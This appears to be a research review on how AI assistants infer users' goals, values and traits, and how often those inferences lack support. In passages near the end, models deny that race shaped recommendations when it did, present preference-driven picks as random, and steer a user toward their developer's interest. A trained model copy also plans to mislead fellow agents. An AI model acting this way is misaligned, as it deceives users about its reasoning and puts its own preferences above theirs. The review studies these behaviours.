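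The question about stress comes closest to asking about goals, because what worries people depends largely on what they are trying to achieve or protect. The rate of unsupported claims for this question ranged from 34.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 45.3% for Qwen3-8B. Of every ten claims in a typical answer, about two repeated what the user had said, four were sensible guesses, and four had no support in the three facts.

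The models over-inferred less about users who defied stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights, than about users who fitted them (37.0% compared with 44.8%). All 12 models showed this difference, and Sun and colleagues take it as evidence that models rely on stereotypes. But the rate for neutral users was 43.9%, almost as high as for stereotypical ones. Unusual facts may instead give a model more to write about, so it invents less.

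### Unsupported claims can be true

The 42% of claims classed as over-inference were not necessarily false, because the judge classified claims using only the three facts, even when the hidden profile confirmed them. If a model tells Alex "you are probably single", that counts as over-inference even if Alex is single. The judge also recorded whether claims matched the profile, but the paper gives no totals for the six requests. Many claims couldn't be checked against the profile anyway, because its 15 attributes don't cover details such as the lighting in someone's living room.

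The rules also made a high rate more likely. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that the user was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated because none of the three facts mentioned a trip. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rate an upper bound for such requests. Two of the requests asked what the model thinks about the user's home or worries, which invites a guess. A cautiously worded guess does not mislead a user who asked for one, but cautious wording made no difference to the count. One of the paper's examples of a stereotype is a statement that an engineer's apartment "probably" has a modern design.

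The judge seems to have been slightly lenient. One person, who could not see the judge's labels, classified 400 claims, 100 from each of the judge's four classes. The person and the judge agreed on the exact class for 89.8% of the claims (kappa .863), and on whether a claim was over-inference for 95% (kappa .900). Most disagreements were over claims the judge had called reasonable; the person found 14 of those 100 unsupported. Weighted by how common each class was in the full results, the person's labels would give an average over-inference rate of about 46%, compared with the judge's 42%. The study used only one human reader, and another might have judged the claims differently.

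### Listing inferences and writing for the user

The models were more accurate when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer. Each model received the same three facts and had to list every claim it could reasonably make about the user, mark each as stated or inferred, and explain its reasoning. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect, depending on the model.

Sun and colleagues subtract these figures from the over-inference rates and report an average gap of 38.6 percentage points, but the two sets of figures measure different things. For example, "Alex's apartment has warm lighting" is over-inference, but it is incorrect only if something in the profile contradicts it. To measure the gap properly, the judge would have to sort the listed inferences into the same four classes. Stereotypes and fabrications would probably make up more than 4.6% of them.

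The contrast is still informative, because the requests pushed the models in opposite directions. One asked for reasonable claims with reasons attached, while the request for a recommendation letter ended with an instruction to make it convincing. An assistant may therefore give a careful list when a user asks "what do you know about me?" but make much looser claims in a letter or a piece of advice, and the user would not discover this by checking the list.

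### Can models audit themselves?

If models can recognise unsupported claims, they could remove them before the user sees them. To test this, the researchers had each model go back over its own answers, pick out the claims about the user and sort them into the four classes. These are six of the 12 results:

| Model | Over-inference by the model's own audit | Over-inference according to the judge |
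|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models that reported less over-inference tended to over-infer more. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −.60. With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −.90 to +.06). It also depends heavily on the two models at the top of the table. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published rates is −.33.

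The safer conclusion is that models differ in how strictly they label claims, so a company can't compare the honesty of two models by asking each to grade itself. Models also differ in how many claims they count. GPT-5.5 counted an average of about 34 in each of its own answers, while the judge counted 12.

A model's audit is more useful for comparing its own answers with one another. The researchers used the judge's labels to split each model's answers into a half with more over-inference and a half with less. They then calculated how often, given one answer from each half, the model's own audit would give the higher rate to the answer from the worse half. Chance would be 50%. The result was 58% for Qwen3-8B, about 80% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 83% for Qwen3.6-plus, the highest. Eight of the 12 models reached 75% or more.

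A developer could use such audits to decide which answers to check more closely. But these figures are for whole answers. The models and the judge split the answers into different claims, so the study couldn't test whether a model can identify which claim about Ruth has no support.

### Guesses kept in memory

An unsupported claim in an assistant's memory can influence many later answers, while the same claim in a letter does limited damage if the user reads the letter and corrects it. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot to see what happens to guesses over time. The 12 models talked with two invented users for eight rounds and updated a set of notes after each message.

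Most models kept adding inferred attributes to their notes. GPT-5.5's average rose from 18.5 attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 15.5 to 104.5. GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15 because it replaced most of its entries every round.

The models that added the most entries rarely removed any. GPT-5.5 dropped 0.4% of its entries per round. At that rate, about 97 of every 100 entries from the first round would remain after the eighth. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. In the second round, GPT-5.5 noted that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept the note even after the user described, in the seventh round, visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

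With only two users, the exact numbers mean little. The instructions also encouraged the notes to grow by telling the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The notes had sections for personality, demographics and predictions, which encouraged guessing. Some of the growth was surely legitimate, since every message brought new information, but the researchers did not separate supported entries from unsupported ones when they counted them. The note about city life is better evidence than the totals, because the instructions allowed GPT-5.5 to delete it.

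Memory systems, which extract notes from conversations and store them for an assistant, can also pick up things the assistant said. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial and open-source systems on long invented conversations with 20 users, and GPT-4o compared the notes with an answer key. In the shorter version of the test, the notes' accuracy ranged from 32% to 62%. Notes about things in the answer key were right 86% to 92% of the time, so the low scores came mostly from additional material the systems stored.

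In one example, the assistant said that a user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user named Linda and Joseph instead, but the memory system still saved Mark's name. In other conversations, the assistant mentioned a false detail and the user neither confirmed nor corrected it. The systems stored between 19% and 55% of such details. MemOS stored the most, and it also found the most genuine information. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MemOS.

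A model's guess about a user's values could plausibly end up stored as fact. If an assistant tells Ruth "since family comes first for you" and she moves on to her next question without objecting, a memory system might record the assistant's claim as a fact about her.

### Real conversations are harder

All of these tests used invented users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared invented users with real ones. It used 47 people from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 30 invented users from three earlier tests, including *CUPID*. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, read each history and listed lasting facts and preferences about the user. Three paid annotators then checked 1,983 of these attributes against the conversations and marked each as making sense, possibly making sense, or not making sense.

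The annotators found problems with "an additional 22%" of the attributes from real conversations, compared with those from invented users. The total share of attributes from real conversations that had problems was higher than 22%. In one batch of 250 attributes, the annotators accepted only 58% on average.

Real users are harder to understand than invented ones, partly because they say less about themselves outright. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory test built from 2,500 WildChat dialogues and reports that invented dialogues tend to be too explicit and that models had trouble extracting traits that real users only implied. Accuracy on invented users may therefore overstate how well an assistant understands the people who use it.

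Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 work out what was wrong with the 1,225 attributes that annotators had doubted or rejected:

| Problem | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One request for a translation becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt doesn't contain what the attribute relies on |
| Confusion of task and user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
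| Not about the person | 6.0% | The attribute only describes the task at hand |
| Other | 3.7% | |

The most common error is treating a single occasion as evidence of a lasting trait. In Ruth's case, a model would make this error if it inferred "puts family first" from one evening in her calendar. The error in the third row is mistaking a pasted letter for the user's own words.

Google describes similar faults in Gemini but does not say how often they occur. Its "Personal Intelligence" feature, launched in January 2026, draws on a user's emails, photos and searches. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of someone who buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother's birthday and is then mistaken by the model for a fan. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example in which much stronger evidence still leads to a wrong conclusion.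 Gemini may assume from hundreds of photos of a man at a golf course that he loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son.

More photos wouldn't correct this error, because a father watching his son play takes as many pictures at the golf course as a keen golfer. A photo of him there on a day when his son was away would distinguish the two cases.

### When readers disagree about support

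The three annotators often disagreed, with a kappa of .314 compared with .900 in MirageBench. The 1,225 doubtful attributes are 62% of the total, so probably at least one of the three annotators doubted most of the attributes, while another often accepted them. Much of the difference in kappa comes from the tasks. The person who checked MirageBench's judge had three short facts and a detailed set of rules, while Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators long, messy conversations and asked whether a description of the user made sense.

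In real conversations, no sharp line separates supported claims from unsupported ones. Someone who asks for three French translations in a month may be learning French, or may have a French landlord. Any single rate of unsupported claims therefore depends partly on how charitably the readers judged the claims.

Models are not yet good at applying the readers' standard either. Zhang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to pick out the problematic attributes. Given the same instructions as the annotators, the models were right about 64% to 68% of the time. A program that approved every attribute would have been right about 65% of the time, because the published scores imply that about 35% of the attributes in this test were problematic.

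When the instructions described the typical errors, the models flagged more attributes. GPT-5.4 then caught 97% of the problematic attributes, up from 48%, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. RoBERTa, a small, older model trained on the annotators' judgments, best balanced catching problems against avoiding false alarms. It caught 93% of the problems, and 59% of its warnings were correct.

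Even an imperfect checker can help if the system revises flagged attributes instead of deleting them. In the batch of 250 attributes, the researchers sent the flagged ones back to Llama for revision, and the annotators' acceptance rate rose from 58% to above 90%. Part of this gain may come from weaker claims. "Once asked for a French translation" is hard to dispute, but it gives an assistant less information than "is learning French" would if it were true. Losing some detail is worth it to avoid inventing claims about what someone wants from life.

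### Using a true attribute where it doesn't belong

A model can also apply a well-supported attribute to an unrelated request. Suppose Ruth wants to pay off her mortgage early, and she asks for ideas for her daughter's costume. If the assistant suggests the cheapest fabric because of the mortgage, it has assumed that this goal determines her choice of costume.

Zhang and colleagues had people and models decide which user attributes should influence the answer to a given request. Each annotator selected about 20% of the attributes, while the models selected 40% to 60%. For a factual question about music theory, one model, Qwen3-4B, selected the user's creativity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most precise of the five main models, but the annotators agreed with only 37% of the attributes it selected.

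The models agreed with one another (average kappa .597) more than the annotators did (.426), and much more than they agreed with the annotators (.300). A second model is therefore a weak check on whether an attribute is relevant, since it probably has the same tendency as the first.

Older models did even worse on a test of this problem. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) paired requests with stored preferences that sometimes didn't apply. For example, a user who likes strongly rhythmic music might ask for something to fall asleep to. When they should have ignored the preference, people did so 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. The researchers had reminded the models to consider whether each preference applied.

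Venkatachary calls this fault "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia and gets a tour of its coffee shops.

### Better results from emails

Other studies found far fewer problems. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that watches what people do on their computers and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. Before adding a statement, it looks up related ones and revises them if necessary. In the main test, the system ran on Llama 3.3 70B and read the last 200 emails of 18 people, most of whom came from one university. Each participant then marked ten of its statements as right or wrong.

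On average, participants marked 76% of the statements as right, and they confirmed every statement with the highest confidence score. The model's confidence was generally too low, which is better for an assistant than overconfidence because low confidence in a claim gives it a reason to ask before acting.

Shaikh and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy, and cite a Brier score of 0.17 as evidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the system's confidence in each statement, expressed as a probability, and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

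The Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than what a system would get by giving every statement the same confidence of 76%. That system would score about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) without distinguishing right statements from wrong ones. In a second study, the system watched five people's screens for five days. The participants marked 79% of its statements as right, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement 50% confidence. The system's highest confidence scores seem trustworthy, but its middle and lower ones are not very informative.

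Looking up and revising earlier statements improved the scores. A version that revised its statements without looking up relevant older ones was almost as accurate, at 73%, but its Brier score was 0.36.

Some of the statements were also easy to agree with, such as one saying that a participant was aware of the risks of investing. The system could mistake other people's words for evidence about the user. For example, it inferred with fairly high confidence that one participant was interested in the contents of a phishing email they had received.

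### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

The best evidence about a commercial assistant comes from ChatGPT histories that users donated for research. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 80 people's histories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Of these people, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in total. ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without an explicit request from the user.

The paper's abstract states that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. Word overlap is a poor test of meaning. Ruth wrote that she was leaving an insurance company to join a start-up. The memory "Ruth wants to join an insurance company" would share five of its seven words with her message but reverse her plans. The average overlap also falls to 47% if one looks only at the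 message that led ChatGPT to save the memory.

A second analysis in the same paper gives better evidence on this question. GPT-4o read each memory alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it.

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

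One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o rated this as logically inferred. Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this as weakly supported, since people also ask for such lists for a friend or a party. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

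The 9% in the last two rows could be too high or too low. Some memories came from user-uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see, so it wrongly judged them unsupported. But the history it read also included earlier memories, so a guess ChatGPT had already saved could count as support for a later one.

The 65 people had an average of about 32 memories each. If 9% of those memories lack good support, each person has about three unsupported memories on average.

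### Why the figures differ so much

These studies measured different things, which is why their figures can all be right.

| Study | What the system did | What it knew | The question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Wrote something personal on request | Three facts | Do the facts support the claim? | 42% unsupported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Listed a user's lasting attributes | Past conversations | Does this make sense to a reader? | 42% not accepted in one batch |
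| Shaikh and colleagues | Wrote statements with confidence scores | 200 emails | Does the user say it is true? | 24% wrong |
| Dash and colleagues | Saved a note when it seemed useful | The user's chats | Does the history support the note? | 9% weakly supported or unsupported |

ChatGPT could wait to save a memory until a user said something clear. In the conversations where it saved at least one, it did so after 2,050 of 22,971 user messages, about one in 11. Models in MirageBench, however, had to describe a stranger's home immediately. With the same models and facts, changing only the request raised MirageBench's rate of unsupported assertions from 27% to 58%.

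The judge's ratings also depend on how much it sees. GPT-4o rated memories 3.4 out of 5 on average when it read only the message that had triggered each one, and it rated the same memories 4.25 when it read the full history. MirageBench's judge always had only three facts in which to look for support.

Asking users whether a statement is true gives different results again, because users also confirm unsupported guesses that happen to be true. In an invented example, a system makes 100 claims about Ruth, and what she said supports 60 of them. If 54 of the supported claims and 22 of the 40 unsupported ones are true, Ruth would confirm 76 of the 100. A system could therefore match the accuracy that Shaikh and colleagues found while over-inferring as much as the models in MirageBench.

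A realistic rate of unsupported assertions is a third to a half when an assistant knows little about a user and has to write something personal. About a tenth is a better estimate for notes it saves selectively from long conversations. Neither figure is specific to goals and values, which may be harder to support than names and jobs. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of ChatGPT's memories described the user's state of mind, and 73% of those (about 38% of all memories) recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. The support ratings combine all types of memory, so the share of saved goals that rest on a guess is unknown.

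## What do models assume about a user when the conversation says little?

When Ruth asks for a resignation letter, an assistant has to choose a tone and length before it knows which she prefers. Even if it doesn't state a guess about her, the letter it writes will assume something about what she wants. In Bayes' rule, this starting assumption is the prior, and the less a user has revealed, the more the prior determines the conclusion. Treating every possibility as equally likely is also a prior, and often a bad one. If 70% of people in Ruth's position put family before career, an observer who starts at 50% is ignoring useful information.

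### When a group average helps and when it misleads

When nothing else is known about a person, the most common answer in their group is the best single guess. This guess is most useful when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. An assistant that assumes a user in London wants British spelling will usually be right, and a user who wants something else can say so in a few words. The guess is riskier when the user can't see that the assistant has made it, or when the answer affects a major decision. The mistakes also always affect the same people, those who differ from their group.

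Suppose 100 parents are changing jobs, and 70 put family first while 30 put career first. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Some ask the assistant how to prepare for a product launch at the weekend. This is a weak cue because 50% of the career-first parents would ask it, and so would 40% of the family-first parents.

| | Ask about the launch | Don't ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family first | 28 | 42 | 70 |
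| Career first | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Of the 43 parents who ask, 28 put family first, so the cue should lower the probability of "family first" from 70% to 65%, which still leaves it the more likely answer. A model that always picks the more likely answer will say "family first" for all 100 parents. It will be right about 70 of them but wrong about all the parents who put career first. If the model instead said "career first" for every parent who asks, it would be right about 15 of the 30 career-first parents, but about only 57 parents in total.

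A career-first parent would need to give four independent cues of this strength before "career-first" became the likelier answer. The odds start at 7 to 3 against it (about 2.33), and a career-first parent is 1.25 times as likely as other parents to give each cue. Three cues together shift the odds by a factor of 1.95, which is less than 2.33, and four shift them by 2.44.

Models may rely on group averages, which would fit both their weaker results for counter-stereotypical preferences in *PersonaMem-v2* and their stereotyped claims in MirageBench. A model may also be wrong about the average itself, or about whether the user belongs to the group.

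### A hidden guess about the user

A model can make a guess about a user that never appears in its answers. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for such guesses in three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked for advice six times about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. One template reads "I often eat {}, it's my favorite food", and the researchers filled the gap with a neutral item such as bread or a stereotyped one such as miso soup. They took most of the stereotypes from social science research.

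Some users stated their group in the introduction and others did not, so the researchers could compare neutral conversations with stereotyped ones. They could also create users whose interests went against stereotypes of their stated group, such as a man who likes designing clothes.

The researchers used linear probes to read the model's hidden guess about the user's group. Each layer of a model represents text as a long list of numbers. A linear probe scores each possible group by multiplying these numbers by weights and adding up the results. The researchers trained the probes on introductions that either stated a group or gave no information, each followed by an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is". The probes learned to sort these introductions perfectly. The researchers then inserted the same unfinished sentence at later points in the conversations and recorded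 which group the probes picked. As a check, they also measured which group the model gave the highest probability as the next word.

Two kinds of question tested the models' behaviour. Some were direct, such as "What is my race?" Others were indirect and requested something that depended on the same information, such as films that represent people from the user's background.

When users hadn't stated their group, models asked about it directly named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma picked "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Some indirect questions also revealed the guess. When a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

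The probe readings need to be interpreted with some caution. In neutral conversations, the readings from Gemma's probes became increasingly random as the conversation went on, and the age probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child" without any evidence. The researchers had trained the probes only on introductions, so they may be inaccurate on later text. The conversations that contained stereotypes also had unusually many of them. Six stereotypes in a row that point to the same group are some evidence of who the user is, and an ideal observer would take them into account.

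A model that lets stereotypes override what the user has said is harder to excuse. Suppose a man states his gender and then mentions six independent interests, each twice as likely to come from a woman. Together, the interests favour "woman" by 64 to 1. But if men are 1,000 times as likely as women to introduce themselves as men, an ideal observer would still be about 94% sure that he is a man.

The three models usually kept a user's stated identity when it conflicted with a stereotype. Gemma's probe more often picked the stereotyped group for users who had introduced themselves as non-binary or White, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these cases, it picked the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Most stereotypes had little effect on Llama, but its probe still picked the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Stereotypes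 also affected Gemma's answers to indirect questions. When a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, the share of these answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guess by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the right group to the model's internal numbers. After this correction, when the user had stated a group, the model's top guess at the end of the conversation was that group in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Adding too large a multiple produced garbled answers that consisted only of the group's name.

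The correction failed when users had said nothing about their identity. When the researchers pushed the models towards "no information", the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probes were trained with bland greetings as the examples of "no information", so that setting may represent a bland greeting rather than uncertainty about the user. Most requests for help don't state the user's identity, so the method failed in the more common situation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and larger ones may behave differently.

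### How a guess about race changes recommendations

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) measured how such guesses affect advice about important decisions. The researchers sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models from 2024, asking for recommendations of American universities to apply to or neighbourhoods to live in. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black." Others only hinted at it through dialect or through something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The rest gave no indication of race. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate what share of the people at each recommended university or in each recommended neighbourhood were of the user's race.

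Stating a race changed the recommendations strongly. Hints about associated activities had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. After giving its recommendations, each model also had to say whether the user's race had influenced them. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neighbourhood recommendations:

| User's race | Share of residents of that race when the request gave no indication | When it did, and the model denied that race mattered | When it did, and the model said race mattered |
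|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |

The models' responses were more likely to mention race's influence on the recommendations when that influence was large. But for users who weren't White, the recommendations still differed significantly from the default when the responses stated that race had no influence. When a request only hinted at race, the responses mentioned using it at most 7.7% of the time.

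The models also attributed values and tastes to users. They mentioned "tight-knit" and "traditional" communities more often to users who said they were Hispanic or Asian, although these users had not said in their requests that they liked tradition. If Ruth had mentioned that she was Hispanic, a similar model might have emphasised tradition in its advice without evidence that she valued it.

Removing every sign of race did not produce neutral recommendations. White users received much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, so the default already suited them. Other users had to reveal more to get recommendations that reflected their group. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because White people are the largest racial group in the United States and even a list chosen without regard to race would include many places with a large White population.

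A user who states her race may want the model to consider it, for example because she hopes to live near people who share her background. But the models' recommendations often reflected a narrow picture of the group. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users who had stated their race contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the test, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

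### Four opinions and a political identity

Political views are closer to values, and an assistant can carry them over from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) invented users with opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One user had opinions typical of US Republican voters and another had those typical of Democratic voters, but neither named a party. The researchers stored the opinions in ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, using either its memory or its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations.

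When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended secure borders and church programmes to the Republican user with custom instructions, and action on climate change and education for girls to the Democratic one. None of the four stored opinions concerned borders, religion or the climate. ChatGPT evidently inferred other opinions that often accompany the stored ones among American voters. This inference relies on another group average, and it would be wrong about someone who opposes abortion but wants more immigration.

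The study is too small to show how large the effect is. Most questions had only one answer per condition, and the researchers didn't measure how much answers vary when nothing about the user changes. They compared two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they shared by the number that appeared in either. On average, the overlap between answers for the two versions of the Republican user was .23, slightly less than the overlap between Republican and Democratic answers (.24). Word overlap therefore doesn't distinguish the two political identities, and the conclusion is based mainly on the researchers' reading of the answers.

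ChatGPT's answers to a user with no stored opinions were more like its answers to the Democratic user (.31 with memory and .32 with custom instructions) than its answers to the Republican user (.25 and .26). Its default may therefore suit some political views better than others. Some Republican opinions were also harder to store. ChatGPT saved support for diversity programmes after a single message, but it saved opposition to them only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember, after about 20 messages had had no effect. The researchers used one account for each user, and the order of the messages also seems to have mattered, but the result raises the possibility that assistants record some views more readily than others.

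### Do models project their own leanings?

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B using four stories from a 1977 experiment on people. They told each model which option it had chosen and asked what share of the public would agree. In a story about a vote on space research, GPT-4 estimated 60% support when told it had voted in favour and 40% when told it had voted against. Each model showed a difference of this kind in three of the four stories. But the researchers assigned the choices and asked about the public in general, so the experiment doesn't show that a model attributes its own leanings to a particular user.

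Models have leanings on values that are relevant to what they assume about a user. Liscio and colleagues used linear probes, trained on texts labelled with Schwartz values, to track the values three open models expressed over ten turns of conversation. Without any instruction, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B all favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. When the researchers pushed the assistant towards one value and the simulated user towards its opposite, the side that matched the model's original leaning won in 39 of 48 cases. They tested only five scenarios for each pair of values. The probes matched the labels on their training texts moderately well, but the researchers did not check them against human judgments of the conversations.

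In Yun and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated self-direction in the people whose chats it read. The match with Liscio and colleagues' result is suggestive, but they tested Qwen and Llama, not Gemini. They also used probes to measure the values an assistant expressed, rather than the values a model attributed to users, as Yun and colleagues did.

The bias could equally come from Gemini's training text or from the topics that participants chose. If the training text exaggerated how much people care about independence, Gemini would start with a mistaken assumption about users, whatever its own leanings. Topics seem to have mattered for one participant, who had mostly discussed schoolwork. He noticed that when the AI guessed about subjects he had never raised, it ranked technology and mathematics above everything else.

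Models' own preferences affect what they do for users. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to choose between two of the activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at .82 with how often it picked each activity, but the correlation fell to .14 when it could use a coin-flipping tool. Most of the other models were also biased, though Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were not at their highest reasoning setting. The models usually presented their choices as random. Their own ratings generally explained the choices better than their ratings of what would be good for the user, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to separate their effects completely.

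Another of their tests involved a decision like Ruth's. A user was considering leaving an interesting job for a better-paid one and asked for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper arguing that employees can make their own jobs more interesting. It did so in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. An assistant could therefore steer someone towards its own preference without being wrong about what they value.

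To test projection, researchers could train one copy of a model to favour self-direction and another to favour security, then have both infer values from the same chats, taken from people who had completed a values questionnaire. If models project, the first copy should attribute more self-direction to these people than the second does, especially when the chats contain little evidence. The researchers should also ask each copy what people in general value, to check whether the training changed that estimate too. The chats should come from before the experiment, because assistants can influence the people they talk to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards values with a personal focus, which include self-direction.

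No published study appears to have tested what models assume about a user when the conversation says little. The closest is an experiment on motives in *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), which trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, papers and forum posts about the people who use AI. The texts covered the same tasks for every copy but gave different reasons why people do them. The copy trained on texts saying that users mostly want to exploit others found bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies and the original model. When a request could serve good or bad ends, that copy was just as suspicious of a user with a record of helping others as of one with a record of exploiting them.

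Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on texts about AI systems that misbehave. When five agents running on this copy shared a simulated lake, they overfished it until it collapsed in all 15 runs, whereas groups running on the original model kept theirs going. Yet when the copy was given claims that users are exploitative, it endorsed them only 7.8% of the time. This is evidence against a simple form of projection, in which a model that behaves selfishly also attributes selfishness to users.

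Training a model on texts about users also seems to affect how the model itself behaves. The copy trained on texts about exploitative users became exploitative. When it shared the lake with four agents running on the original model, it privately planned to mislead them in every run. A version whose training texts left out descriptions of how assistants behave also caused the lake to collapse. If a model favours self-direction and also overestimates it in users, the same training text may have produced both.

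## Do users notice when a model is wrong about them?

Assistants often don't show users the guesses behind their answers, and users can't correct a guess they never see. When an assistant does say what it thinks a user wants, the user seems to be the best judge of whether it is right. Users catch many mistakes this way, especially factual ones, but experiments on how people judge claims about themselves suggest that they miss many others.

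### What ChatGPT users made of inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chat histories. GPT-4.1 mini extracted facts from parts of up to 100 of each person's recent conversations, and GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, drew an average of 411 inferences per person from those facts. Participants explored their inferences for 15 to 20 minutes, then each rated 12 of them (one participant rated 11). They used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how much they agreed that each inference was accurate, that they were comfortable with it, and that it would be valuable for the system to know.

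| Participants' rating | Number of inferences | Share of all 215 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (4 or 5) | 166 | 77.2% |
| Accurate, but not useful for the system to know | 23 | 10.7% |
| Accurate, but uncomfortable | 15 | 7.0% |
| In the middle (3) | 15 | 7.0% |
| Inaccurate (1 or 2) | 34 | 15.8% |
| Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 | 10.2% |

Some accurate inferences were unwelcome because of their subject. One participant felt that an inference about gender identity, based on a chat about legal records, was a slight violation in the current political climate. Another didn't want anyone to learn what was new in their unpublished research. A third used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Of the 18 participants, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, although most reacted to the tool with interest rather than distress.

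The mistakes that participants described were fairly easy to recognise because each person could compare the claim with something they knew for certain. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one person had pasted in as a fact about that person, gave another the wrong name, and treated a third person's single request as a habit. Ruth would object just as quickly if an assistant took a stranger's letter for her own and concluded that she had lived abroad, but she would have nothing so definite to check the claim against if it told her that she puts family before career.

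The paper gives no separate accuracy figure for values, because the tool groups them with personality and thinking style. It gives none for goals either, and such a figure would be imprecise because each participant rated two inferences about goals, for a total of 36. If participants had accepted 28 of these (78%), the true acceptance rate for such inferences could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

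### Why 77% is not an accuracy rate

The 215 rated inferences were only 3% of the 7,395 that the tool produced, and they weren't a random sample. In each of six categories, participants chose one inference that stood out to them. The tool then added the inference it had scored as most sensitive from the rest. An inference can stand out because it is especially accurate or because it is absurd, and sensitive claims, such as those about health, may be right more or less often than claims about hobbies. The acceptance rate for all 7,395 inferences could therefore be higher or lower than 77%.

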